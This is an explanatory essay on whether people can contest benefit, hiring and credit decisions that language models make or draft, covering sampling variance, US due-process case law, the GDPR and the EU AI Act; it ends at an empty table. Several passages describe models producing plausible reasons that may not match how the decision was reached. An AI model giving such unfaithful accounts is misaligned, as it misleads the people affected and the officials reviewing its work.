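# Can a person meaningfully contest a decision made by a language model?

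## What does it mean to contest a decision, and how does a language model make one?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Government bodies and companies have begun to use them in decisions about particular people, such as who gets a benefit, a visa or a job interview, which grants continue, and which accounts stay open. The agency or company using the model is the deployer. The person the decision is about is the affected person, who usually did not choose the system and may not know it exists.

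To contest a decision is to argue that it was wrong and should be reversed. When a human official made the decision, the familiar steps are to ask for the reasons, point out the mistake, and appeal to someone higher up, though people short of money or time find even these hard. It isn't obvious that the same steps work when a language model produced the reasons, or when the model might have given the opposite answer if it had been run again on the same papers.

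Money is part of the reason U.S. states are adopting AI. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), a policy analyst says that President Trump's tax and spending law has helped move state governments into the AI era. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* explains that most states whose payment error rate for food benefits reaches 6 percent will eventually have to cover 5 to 15 percent of the cost, and that the national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent. But Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) points out that this rate leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turned away. A state could therefore lower its error rate while refusing eligible people, so it matters a good deal whether those people can challenge the refusal.

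### Contesting, recourse and justification

Suppose an employer's software rejects a job application. The applicant might ask what to do differently next time and learn that one more internship would have been enough for an interview. Recourse is what a person can change about their situation to get a different decision in future. An applicant who thinks the rejection was a mistake might instead contest it, which means trying to have it undone. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish the two by whether the person wants to change a future decision or a past one, even if they need some of the same facts for both.

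Recourse and contestation also start from opposite assumptions. Someone seeking recourse takes the decision as correct and adapts to it, while someone contesting it presumes that it may be incorrect and looks for evidence. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) builds its definition on this contrast. The two therefore need different information. "You would have had an interview if you were white" is useless as advice, but it is about the best evidence a person contesting the rejection could hope for. Huang and Grote conclude that a single explanation can't be expected to serve both purposes. They add that the deployer may have reasons to hide damaging evidence, since an exposed error can reduce trust in it or lose it money. Advice on how to reapply can also be a way to avoid discussing whether the refusal was right.

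Justifying the system is a separate matter, which concerns whether the deployer should be using the model at all, in anyone's case. The evidence for that is mostly the model's track record. An agency might show that its system decides nine in ten cases correctly. Depending on what the system replaced, that may be a reason to keep it, but it doesn't help a claimant who thinks her own case was decided wrongly.

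Freiesleben and colleagues use the decider's own standards to define when a single decision is wrong. Let y be the fact the decider cares about, say 1 if a claimant really is eligible and 0 if not. A decision that matches y is "normatively correct". Deciders usually can't observe y, so they work from features x (earnings, dates, the employer's statement) and accept some risk of error. They set a threshold τ and grant the claim if the true probability that y = 1, given x, is above τ. A decision that obeys this rule is "epistemically correct". In practice, the deployer applies the model's estimate of that probability to the facts in its records. The affected person can therefore argue that the recorded facts are false, that the model's estimate is poor (one sign is that equally well-supported models disagree about this person), or that the features omit something that would settle the matter.

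Huang and Grote separate the evidence a person must show to trigger a review from the evidence sufficient to overturn the decision, and they build their account on the first, which is the lower bar. That seems right for a layperson, who can rarely prove an error before anyone has examined the file.

A language model may give different answers for the same x, but the discussion so far has treated the decision as a fixed function of the facts.

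### From a file to a decision

The deployer first assembles a prompt, which is everything the model receives. It contains instructions ("decide whether this claimant meets the conditions, and give reasons"), the person's file, and often other material. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that Nevada's planned system for unemployment appeals retrieves passages from a database of state unemployment law and previous appeals to inform its answer. The input therefore includes text that the claimant did not supply and may never see.

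Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes, for every token it knows, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the decision letter is complete. A run is one pass of a file through the model, producing one output. The model works from statistical patterns that training has stored in its parameters, the numbers that define it, and not from a list of eligibility rules that a programmer could print out. Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, notes that nobody can trace with certainty how a particular input led to a particular output.

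A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. The model gives each token a score, and the chance of picking a token is proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose the next token can only be "refuse" or "grant", and the chance of "refuse" is 0.70 at T = 1. That chance falls to about 0.60 at T = 2 and rises to about 0.84 at T = 0.5. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, so every run should end in refusal. The claim and the model's scores are the same at every temperature, so an official who sees a hundred identical refusals at temperature zero can't tell from them how close the decision was.

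The version of the model also matters, because different versions have different parameters and so compute different probabilities from the same file. When Nevada was planning its system in 2024, Gizmodo reported that Google could not yet say which model the state would use. It also reported that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 76 percent of the questions on one legal benchmark correctly, while the lighter Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 66 percent. A claimant would have known either model only as "Google's AI".

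A language model generates the reasons for its decision token by token, just as it generates the decision. If the prompt asks for the decision first and the model writes "refuse", it goes on to write the kind of explanation that tends to follow a refusal. If it had sampled "grant" instead, the explanation would have supported granting. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The answer then depends on that text, so chance can affect the decision earlier. In one run the model might write that the claimant "left" her job, and by the end a refusal is nearly certain; in another it might write that she "lost" it, and the claim succeeds. In both cases the reasons are generated text rather than a record of the computation, and people have to test whether they match it.

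### What job the model had

Much of what the press reports as AI in the benefits system involves no language model, or none that anyone has shown. Michigan's MiDAS, the unemployment fraud system that led to charges against more than 40,000 people in its first two years, dates from 2013. The state's auditor later reviewed 22,000 of its fraud findings and found no fraud in 93 percent of them. Nevada's tool for checking food-benefit cases assigns risk scores, according to Blake. Michigan's new case reader runs on Google's Vertex AI, but that platform hosts both generative models and other kinds of machine learning, so the reader may or may not use a language model. These systems raise some of the same problems as language models, but they don't write fluent letters that could have given the opposite decision on a second run.

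A language model may make the decision itself. The cancellation of federal grants by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency comes close to this, though people still had to act on what ChatGPT produced. According to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026), staff described using ChatGPT, along with keywords about diversity, equity and inclusion, to carry out cuts that a judge held unlawful in May 2026.

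More often, it seems, the model recommends and an official decides. In Nevada, a referee holds the hearing on an unemployment appeal, the Google tool reviews the evidence and the law and drafts a ruling, and the referee signs or changes it. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) described this as already in operation, apparently prematurely. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the launch was still some weeks away. Inaccuracy had delayed it. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and had failed to take in all the documents, faults that the agency's director says it has fixed. The contract requires nine in ten rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. An official may catch the model's error, but as Huang and Grote observe,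 anyone contesting the result then has to work out both what was wrong with the recommendation and what the official did with it.

The model may also write the reasons for a decision made some other way. Pesch imagines a building authority where a separate component determines whether to issue a permit, and the language model is instructed to draft a decision, with an explanation, for that outcome. This example is hypothetical, unlike the other two, but the arrangement is easy to build. The problem is that an applicant could refute every argument in the letter without addressing whatever produced the refusal.

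### One claim, a hundred runs

Consider an invented case. A woman claims unemployment benefit, the agency puts her file through a language model once, and she receives a letter refusing the claim, with reasons. Now suppose somebody takes the identical file, with the same prompt, model version and temperature, and runs it a hundred times. Seventy runs end in refusal and thirty in a grant. The share of repeated runs that end in refusal is the denial rate, and hers is 0.7. (A hundred runs only estimate the rate, to within about nine points either way, but take 0.7 as exact.)

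The 70 percent rate measures how this model behaves on this file under these settings, not how likely she is to be ineligible. On the facts and the law, she may be plainly entitled or plainly not. Her letter may also read just as firmly as one sent to somebody whose claim fails in all hundred runs.

She can't tell from her one letter that three runs in ten would have ended in payment. Knowing this could help her contest the refusal. Huang and Grote count information about a model's uncertainty as potentially helpful in contesting a decision, even though it doesn't explain the decision. A denial rate of 0.7 seems a fair reason for somebody to reopen her file, though it would not show that the refusal was wrong.

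### What a challenge needs

*Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) sets out what makes a government decision open to challenge. It followed a workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates. Some of its requirements are based on due process, the US constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before government takes away life, liberty or property. Adding requirements from the work on contesting gives a list of six for the woman with the refusal letter.

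1. Notice. She has to know that an automated system played a part, and what she would have to present to contest the result. In Nevada the agency does not need people's consent to send their appeals through the tool, and one state senator complains that it happens without their knowledge.

2. Reasons she can understand and answer. Michigan's MiDAS cases could go before an administrative law judge, but nobody could explain the system's findings, and the law professor Michele Gilman told Michigan Advance that this made the human review meaningless.

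3. A decision that the agency can produce again. Landau and colleagues want the same inputs to give the same outputs at the time of the challenge, which requires careful records of the system and its versions. For a language model the decision record would have to include the full prompt with any retrieved passages, the model version, the settings and the output.

4. A way to test which facts mattered, for instance by running the file again with one fact changed. Huang and Grote propose letting affected people put a limited number of such queries to the model themselves.

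5. A reviewer who can decide differently. That includes hearing evidence the system never considered: if the legal test is "medical necessity", Landau and colleagues argue, the factors in the software can't be the only way to prove it. The power to disagree can run out early. A Nevada legal-aid attorney told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own view of the facts for the appeal referee's, so a fact that the model made up and the referee signed might survive in court.

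6. A remedy. If she is right, the agency has to reverse the refusal and pay what it owes, soon enough to matter to someone without wages. Many of the people whom Michigan wrongly accused of fraud did get repayments and damages, after multiple lawsuits.

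## What does constitutional due process require?

The Constitution's Fifth Amendment requires due process of the federal government, and the Fourteenth requires it of the states. Neither amendment specifies what the process must be, so courts have decided that case by case. The leading cases on government benefits are about fifty years old, but much of what they decided still applies to a refusal letter drafted by a language model.

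### A hearing before the money stops

*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) held that New York City's procedure for ending a family's welfare payments did not satisfy due process. The U.S. Supreme Court objected that, before their payments ended, recipients could not speak to the official who decided or question the people whose evidence counted against them. The city's procedure in the late 1960s was fairly careful, but it relied largely on paper. A caseworker discussed doubts about eligibility with the recipient, a supervisor agreed, and the city sent a letter giving reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could send in a written statement. A full hearing came only after the payments had ended.

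The timing mattered because people on welfare have nothing to fall back on. The majority wrote that a mistaken cut-off takes away "the very means by which to live while he waits". So before the payments stop, the recipient must get timely notice with detailed reasons, and a chance to argue in person, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer if she has one. The decision-maker must be impartial, must not have taken part in the decision under review, and must rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing. They must also state their reasons and the evidence behind them, though not in a full opinion. Justice Black objected in dissent that the state would have to keep paying people it owed nothing, and the majority conceded that the state would probably never get that money back.

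Some of these requirements are awkward to apply to a language model. The prompt may contain passages from other people's appeals, as in Nevada, and unless the claimant can see them, the decision rests on material from outside her hearing. The rule against officials reviewing their own decisions is even harder to apply, because the justices had people in mind and did not have to ask whether two runs of the same model count as one decision-maker or two.

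Courts have already applied these principles to ordinary computer systems. Bellovin's *Contestability* cites *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), in which Michigan refused assistance to people because a database wrongly listed them as wanted for felonies. They sued in federal court and won on due process grounds.

### Weighing a safeguard against its cost

A man named Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968, at first for anxiety and a bad back. In 1972 the agency told him that, on the medical evidence, he was no longer disabled. He disputed this in writing, the agency stopped the payments, and he sued, asking for the kind of hearing that *Goldberg* had given welfare recipients. He lost. Justice Powell, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), wrote that due process is flexible, and that deciding what it demands generally means weighing three things:

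1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and how much another safeguard would probably help;
3. the government's interest, including the money and work that the safeguard would cost.

Disability benefits don't depend on poverty, so Powell thought Eldridge was likely to be less needy than a family on welfare, although a final decision took more than a year. (Justice Brennan replied in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and that his family was sleeping in one bed.) The agency's decision also depended mostly on doctors' written reports, which a hearing would do little to improve, and Eldridge's side could already see everything the agency relied on. Extra hearings would cost money that might otherwise go to people who deserved benefits.

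One can read the test as a rough comparison. Let Δp be the amount by which a safeguard reduces the chance of a wrongful refusal, L the harm from such a refusal, and C the safeguard's cost per case. The safeguard is required if Δp × L is greater than C. Powell gave no such formula, and L is hard to quantify for somebody who loses a home, but the formula shows what the two sides have to argue about. Δp is an average because Powell judged the risk of error over "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

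We can assume for now that the Constitution protects the claim of the woman whom the model refuses unemployment benefits in 70 runs out of 100. Her benefit isn't reserved for the poor, but it replaces her wages, so her case falls somewhere between Eldridge's and that of the New York families. She might ask for a replay, the prompt, or a hearing with a person.

A replay means running the same input through the same system again. If the system samples as before, one replay would produce another refusal with probability 0.7, so she would learn very little from it. Ten replays would all end in refusal only about 3 percent of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03), so she would almost certainly learn that the model gives inconsistent answers on her file. The agency would pay for a little computing and for keeping a proper decision record. The gain in accuracy is limited, though, because somebody would still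 have to reopen the file to determine which answer is right, and a model that misreads the same date every time would pass the check.

From the prompt, she could see whether the instructions misstated the legal test, left out a document or included the wrong law, which Nevada's tool sometimes cited in trials. A legal-aid lawyer could check this without understanding how the model works. A faulty instruction also affects everyone whose file goes through the system, so a single challenge might correct many decisions. The agency would only have to provide a copy of a file, with other people's details removed. It might object that claimants would learn to write for the model, and the vendor might call its prompt confidential. Even so, of the options she has, disclosure looks like the one that would help her most relative to the burden on the agency, and it would give her roughly the access that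 Eldridge's side already had.

A hearing would add most if the case depended on whether she quit or her employer dismissed her, and the two gave different accounts. Someone would then have to judge who was believable, and the *Goldberg* majority thought written submissions "wholly unsatisfactory" for that. Hearings are also expensive, because they take up a referee's time and, if payments continue in the meantime, the state may never recover them. Suppose a hearing costs $300 and a wrongful refusal costs the claimant $4,000 (both figures are invented). If hearings would correct 5 refusals in every 100, then Δp × L is $200, less than the cost of a hearing, and the state needn't offer one to everyone before refusing. But if they would correct 15 in 100 among files on which the runs disagree, the figure for those files is $600. Her lawyer could argue that files like hers are the "generality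 of cases" that matters, but somebody would have to test whether mistakes really do cluster there.

*Mathews* also helps the agency, because Justice Powell gave "substantial weight" to the good-faith judgment of the officials who design a benefits procedure. An agency that adopted a model to clear a backlog will ask for the same deference.

### Reasons given after the decision

Under a rule of federal administrative law separate from due process, courts must judge an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). If the refusal letter gives a bad reason, the agency's lawyer cannot defend the refusal in court by offering a good one.

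The managers of a utility holding company bought preferred shares in it, openly and at a fair price, while the Commission was considering plans to reorganize the company. The Commission refused to let them convert those shares into new stock as other shareholders could, saying it was applying the courts' established rules about people in positions of trust. The justices found that those rules didn't forbid the purchases. The Commission then argued that its long experience with reorganizations justified the order. Perhaps it did, but its decision could not stand because the Commission had not relied on that experience when it issued the order. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out that courts are more lenient with Congress and lower courts. They will uphold a statute on grounds that Congress never stated, and a lower court's judgment even if it was reached for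 the wrong reasons.

A language model can write a plausible defence of either outcome in seconds, so a rule against late reasons is worth more to a claimant than it used to be. If an agency refuses her claim and asks a model for better reasons only once she has sued, a court applying *Chenery* should disregard them. (The rule governs federal courts reviewing federal agencies. Against a state agency she would need her state's courts to follow something similar.)

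If the model drafted the original letter and an official signed it, the model's reasons are the agency's reasons. This can help the applicant, because the refusal fails if the letter misstates the legal provision it rests on, even if the agency could have refused her on another ground. But a court will ordinarily accept the letter as the agency's account of its reasons and won't investigate what happened inside the model. In Pesch's imagined building authority, a separate component refuses the permit and the model then writes an explanation to fit. Those reasons were produced after the decision, as the Commission's arguments in court were, but the applicant receives them with the decision. She has a good argument under *Chenery* if the decision record shows that the refusal came before the explanation, but she probably can't make that argument without such a record.

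Winning under *Chenery* may not change the result. When the case went back to the Commission, it reached the same outcome, this time relying on its own experience. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947. Justice Black had complained in 1943 that the majority was only making the Commission use more words, and an agency with a language model can produce more words with almost no effort. But the 1947 majority insisted that the Commission had been "bound to deal with the problem afresh". Rerunning the old prompt with an instruction to leave out the faulty ground hardly seems to meet that requirement.

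### Teachers' scores in Houston

The best-known American cases on algorithms and due process show what judges have been willing to demand, though none involved a language model.

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly by a score that a private company, SAS, computed from their students' test results. Roughly, the score compared the students' improvement with the state average. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated its code as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas records that the district never checked the scores, that teachers could not reproduce their own, and that neither could their expert, who had far more access. Correcting one teacher's score would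 have required paying to recalculate the scores for the whole district, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers, whose employer dismissed them after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court held that due process entitled them to that chance. The Houston judge thought teachers needed the same chance to have their scores checked. In the judge's view, SAS could keep its scoring secret, but the district could not then use the scores to end teachers' careers.

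The ruling let the procedural claim go forward without finally deciding it. It threw out the teachers' other claims, including the claim that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The district then settled. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, from the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss any teacher based on a score the teacher can't independently test.

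The right to test decisive evidence for oneself should also apply to decisions made by a language model. The judge's definition of an accurate score is harder to apply. A score was accurate if working software had applied the company's own formula to the right data, so each teacher had only one correct score. A language model can refuse a claim in one run and grant it in the next while working as designed both times, so the claimant can't say that the agency miscalculated. She would have to argue that a procedure with two "correct" answers about her eligibility is itself arbitrary, which the Houston teachers didn't have to argue.

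### Care budgets in Idaho

Idaho used a spreadsheet to set yearly care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. In July 2011 the state changed the spreadsheet, and many budgets fell. The ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint* alleged cuts of as much as 42 percent. The notices gave the new amount without explaining the drop, according to a summary of the 2015 appeal on the case-law site midpage.

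The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) reports that the state started with 3,512 records to build the tool, but the software could use only 733. Officials expected the tool to set inadequate budgets for 10 to 15 percent of people, but had never checked how many it actually gave too little. When staff still reconsidered budgets on request, they raised 62 percent of those they reviewed. Powell had seen a similar figure in *Mathews*, where by one count 58.6 percent of appeals succeeded, and had called such rates relevant but not controlling, partly because people can bring new evidence on appeal. The Idaho judge had evidence of poor data and no regular testing in addition to the high rate.

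The appeals process was no better. To get a higher budget, people had to show that their "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined that phrase in writing. The state gave no reasons when it turned them down. They also could not use the assessor's scoring booklet at a hearing, because its publisher wanted it kept confidential. The judge applied the *Mathews* test and ordered written standards, reasons, access to the relevant pages under a protective order, and a competent helper for each person who appealed. He also held that the tool was so unreliable that it violated due process in itself, and he told the state to plan regular testing.

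Most of this applies directly to a language model, because it concerns what surrounds the tool. A claimant's lawyer can ask for test results, the standard the agency applied and the material that went in. But a spreadsheet, unlike a language model, can be disputed line by line. One plaintiff's budget started at $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 because of her age and gained $8,881.87 because of where she lived. A language model's parameters contain no line about her age that she could dispute. Even a clear win can take years to have any effect. In November 2025, the plaintiffs' lawyers reported on the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that the state had still not introduced a fair system, nine years after the parties settled.

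### A risk score in Wisconsin

According to midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, a judge denied Eric Loomis probation after he pleaded guilty to two charges. The judge cited his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial program that rates the risk of reoffending, among other factors. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether the program's secrecy had denied Loomis due process by keeping him from challenging its scientific validity. The court ruled against him, finding that the judge had independent reasons for the decision and that the score had not determined it.

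The court did require warnings to accompany the scores from then on. According to *Position* (Rane, 2025), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, judges must be told that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies question whether the program rates minority offenders as high-risk too often. They must also be told that nobody has validated the program on Wisconsin's population and that it was not developed for sentencing. Rane doubts that the warnings protect anybody, since a judge may read them and use the scores as before.

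An agency that uses a language model will want to make the argument that defeated Loomis, that the model only recommends and an official decides on the whole file. Houston's school district argued something similar, but the judge didn't believe it because the district had targets for getting rid of low-scoring teachers. The argument's success therefore depends a good deal on evidence of how often officials depart from the model's recommendations. The argument also fits a language model less well than it fitted COMPAS, which gave the judge a number to consider but left him to supply his own reasons. Nevada's tool drafts the ruling, so if the referee signs it unchanged, the reasons that were supposed to be independent also came from the model.

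Rane argues against the Wisconsin court that if the score made no difference, there was no point in using it, and if it did, Loomis should have been able to examine it. This is slightly too simple, because a score can change the outcome of close cases even if it made no difference in this one. But without access to the program, Loomis would have had difficulty showing that his case was close.

The three rulings have limited authority. The Houston and Idaho opinions come from trial courts, so other courts do not have to follow them, and *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin courts.

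### Can an opaque model satisfy due process at all?

Rane argues that a decision made by a language model can't satisfy due process. Due process gives a person notice so that she can learn the reasons for a decision, and a hearing so that she can challenge those reasons in front of someone neutral. American courts rely on the two sides to expose each other's mistakes. But if even the people who built a model can't explain why it refused a claim, the notice can't contain the real reason, and the claimant's lawyer has nothing to challenge. Publishing the formula for an older scoring tool would have helped a lot, but publishing a model's billions of parameters wouldn't. Bellovin likewise warns that access to the code may be necessary but isn't sufficient. Rane sees a further danger in the fluent explanations that language models write, because a court may mistake them for proper notice. Rane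 concludes that governments shouldn't use such systems for decisions subject to due process.

Rane's two case studies are not enough to support the conclusion. One is COMPAS, where the complaint was about secrecy. The other is Idaho's budget tool, which Rane calls an AI system, although it was a spreadsheet built on bad data. Disclosure and testing could have fixed much of what was wrong in both. The conclusion therefore depends on the technical claim that nobody can yet explain a large model's decisions.

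The natural reply is that due process has never required full access to a decision-maker's mind. Under *Goldberg*, an official must state reasons and point to the evidence but need not write a full opinion, and nobody checks whether the stated reasons capture all of the official's thinking. The air traffic controllers needed the urine samples, but not an explanation of how the laboratory staff thought. Powell took the essence of due process to be notice of the case against a person and an opportunity to meet it. On that view, it doesn't much matter that an opaque model wrote the first draft, so long as the claimant can see the material and argue her side before someone who is free to decide in her favor.

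Which side is right seems to depend on what the model did. *Goldberg* gives people a right to question the witnesses against them, but not the decision-maker. A model that summarizes a file, or reports that a claimant's story is inconsistent, does the work of a witness or a laboratory, and the Houston ruling supports a right to test what it produces. If a referee then hears the evidence and decides independently, the reply looks sound. It is much weaker if the model's output becomes the decision. The reply then rests entirely on the comparison with a human official, and, as Rane points out, people can hold an official to account for lying about the reasons. If a model's stated reasons don't match how it reached the decision, there is nobody to hold to account, and it takes experiments to detect the mismatch.

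### Where the Constitution stops

Due process restrains only the government. If a state agency refuses the woman's claim, she can invoke it, but if a private employer's software rejects her job application, she has to rely on whatever credit, employment or data-protection law offers. Officials who cut federal grants with ChatGPT's help were acting for the government, but a private foundation could have dropped the same projects in the same way without raising a due process question. An agency that buys its software from a company is still bound by due process, as Houston's school district found.

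The person must also stand to lose life, liberty or property. Property includes some jobs and a benefit that a statute promises to everyone who qualifies. Houston teachers on continuing contracts had a protected interest because the district could dismiss them only for good cause, and teachers on fixed terms had one until the term ended. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted that Tennessee teachers who missed a bonus because of a similar score had no protected interest, and they lost their case. A discretionary grant, or a government job that someone has only applied for, is usually not property either.

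This makes the due process claim of the woman with the refusal letter weaker than the *Mathews* exercise assumed. The government stopped payments that Eldridge and the New York families were already receiving, while she has only applied. She would argue that the law entitles anyone who meets the conditions to be paid, so a wrongful refusal takes away something already hers. The Idaho class included new applicants, which gives her argument some support. If a court rejected it, constitutional due process would not cover her claim, and she would have only the appeal rights that legislation gives her.

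## What do data-protection, credit and AI laws add?

Legislation can give people rights where the Constitution gives them none, including rights against private companies. Some of the broadest are in the European Union's main data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since 2018 it has applied to companies and public bodies in every member state, and to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people there. The United States has no general law of this kind, but it has federal rules for particular sectors, such as credit, and a few new state laws.

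### The right to contest in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit or loan would normally qualify. An organization may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented.

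Under Article 22, an organization that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If the organization relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. A benefits agency would usually rely on a law, so a claimant would have to look in that law for her right to contest. Article 22 itself therefore gives more protection to a bank's customer than to somebody claiming unemployment benefit, which is roughly the reverse of the American position.

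Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the organization normally has a month to answer. Other articles let her obtain a copy of her data and correct what is false. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to the evidence they need to contest a decision. These rights are clearest when the file contains a false fact. It is harder to find a provision that would entitle the woman with the refusal letter to learn that thirty runs in a hundred would have ended in payment. She could argue that the logic of a system that samples its answers includes how much they vary, but the text is unclear on this.

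Most of this depends on the word "solely" in Article 22. An agency whose officials sign every refusal will argue that the article doesn't apply. Guidance from Europe's data-protection authorities requires the official's involvement to be more than a token gesture, but leaves open whether Article 22 applies when an official reads the file and nearly always agrees with the model.

### When a score counts as a decision

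The EU Court of Justice considered a similar issue in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the scores to banks. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision.

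The judges held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

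This weakens the defense that a model only recommends, because whether a recommendation counts as a decision depends on how far people rely on it. Suppose a company grades job applicants with a language model, and employers reject nearly everyone with a low grade. The grading company may then count in law as having made the decision, at least if it grades people on its own account rather than just processing files on an employer's instructions.

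The position is less clear when the agency that runs the model also employs the official who signs. The gap that worried the judges doesn't arise, since the agency has all the information. Still, it would be odd to treat the same degree of reliance as a decision when two organizations are involved but not when only one is. The judges set no percentage for "strongly", so much would depend, as in the Loomis case, on how often officials depart from the model's recommendation. If the model also drafts the letters, a claimant could ask how many letters officials sign unchanged.

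### What an explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's finances too weak. The Austrian authorities told Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and a long dispute followed over how much it had to disclose and whether it could withhold information to protect trade secrets.

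The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. The Houston judge, by contrast, let the vendor keep its scoring secret.

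Under this standard, a deployer can't explain a language model's decision by publishing the model's parameters. A letter written by the model is concise and intelligible, but it meets the standard only if its reasons are the ones "actually applied". A deployer is more likely to meet it by disclosing the instructions in the prompt and the personal data the model received. To tell a claimant how different facts would have changed the result, the deployer would have to rerun her file with those facts altered, and do so more than once because the answer can vary by chance. Even then, she might learn only how to do better next time, unless the answers revealed something false or improper, such as an income figure she doesn't recognize.

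This right is also uncertain when the model only recommends, because the duty to explain the logic is tied to decisions under Article 22. If an official decides independently, the claimant may have no right to learn how the model reached its recommendation. She could still ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include whatever the model recorded about her. But in 2014 the same court held that the facts about the applicant in an immigration file were personal data and the legal analysis was not. She might therefore get the model's summary of her employment history without its argument for refusing her claim.

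### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, fills part of this gap. Article 86 applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if an official signs the decision. High-risk uses include deciding on public benefits, screening job applicants, rating people's credit and examining visa applications. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't give her a right to appeal, so she would need the GDPR or national law for that.

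The act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for a claimant whose appeal takes a year, unless another law requires longer. For most systems, the act states what the logs are for, mainly spotting risks and monitoring the system, but doesn't list what they must contain. A deployer could therefore satisfy the act without keeping the full prompt, and then nobody could replay the decision.

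These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed many of them. The delay is in the AI part of a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws. That part took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the logging duties for benefits, hiring, credit and visa systems until December 2, 2027, along with the duties to design these systems for human oversight and to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

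The regulation did not amend or expressly postpone Article 86, which has applied since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A deployer can therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 until December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt from almost the whole act until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. If replacing a language model with a newer version counts as a significant change, many of these exemptions may not last long.

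The regulation also leaves GDPR Article 22 unchanged. The Commission had proposed, in a separate part of the package, to amend the article so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal would not have changed the paragraph that contains the right to contest.

### What American lenders and two states must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under its regulations the reasons must be specific, so a lender can't give "you failed to reach the qualifying score" or internal policy as a reason. According to the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A lender that pasted a language model's plausible but untrue explanation into its letter would therefore break the rule. But the notice can be very short.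 Under the commentary, a lender can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

California and Colorado go further from January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states' rules, and Colorado's are in *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly).

| Law | Who must comply | What the person can learn | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
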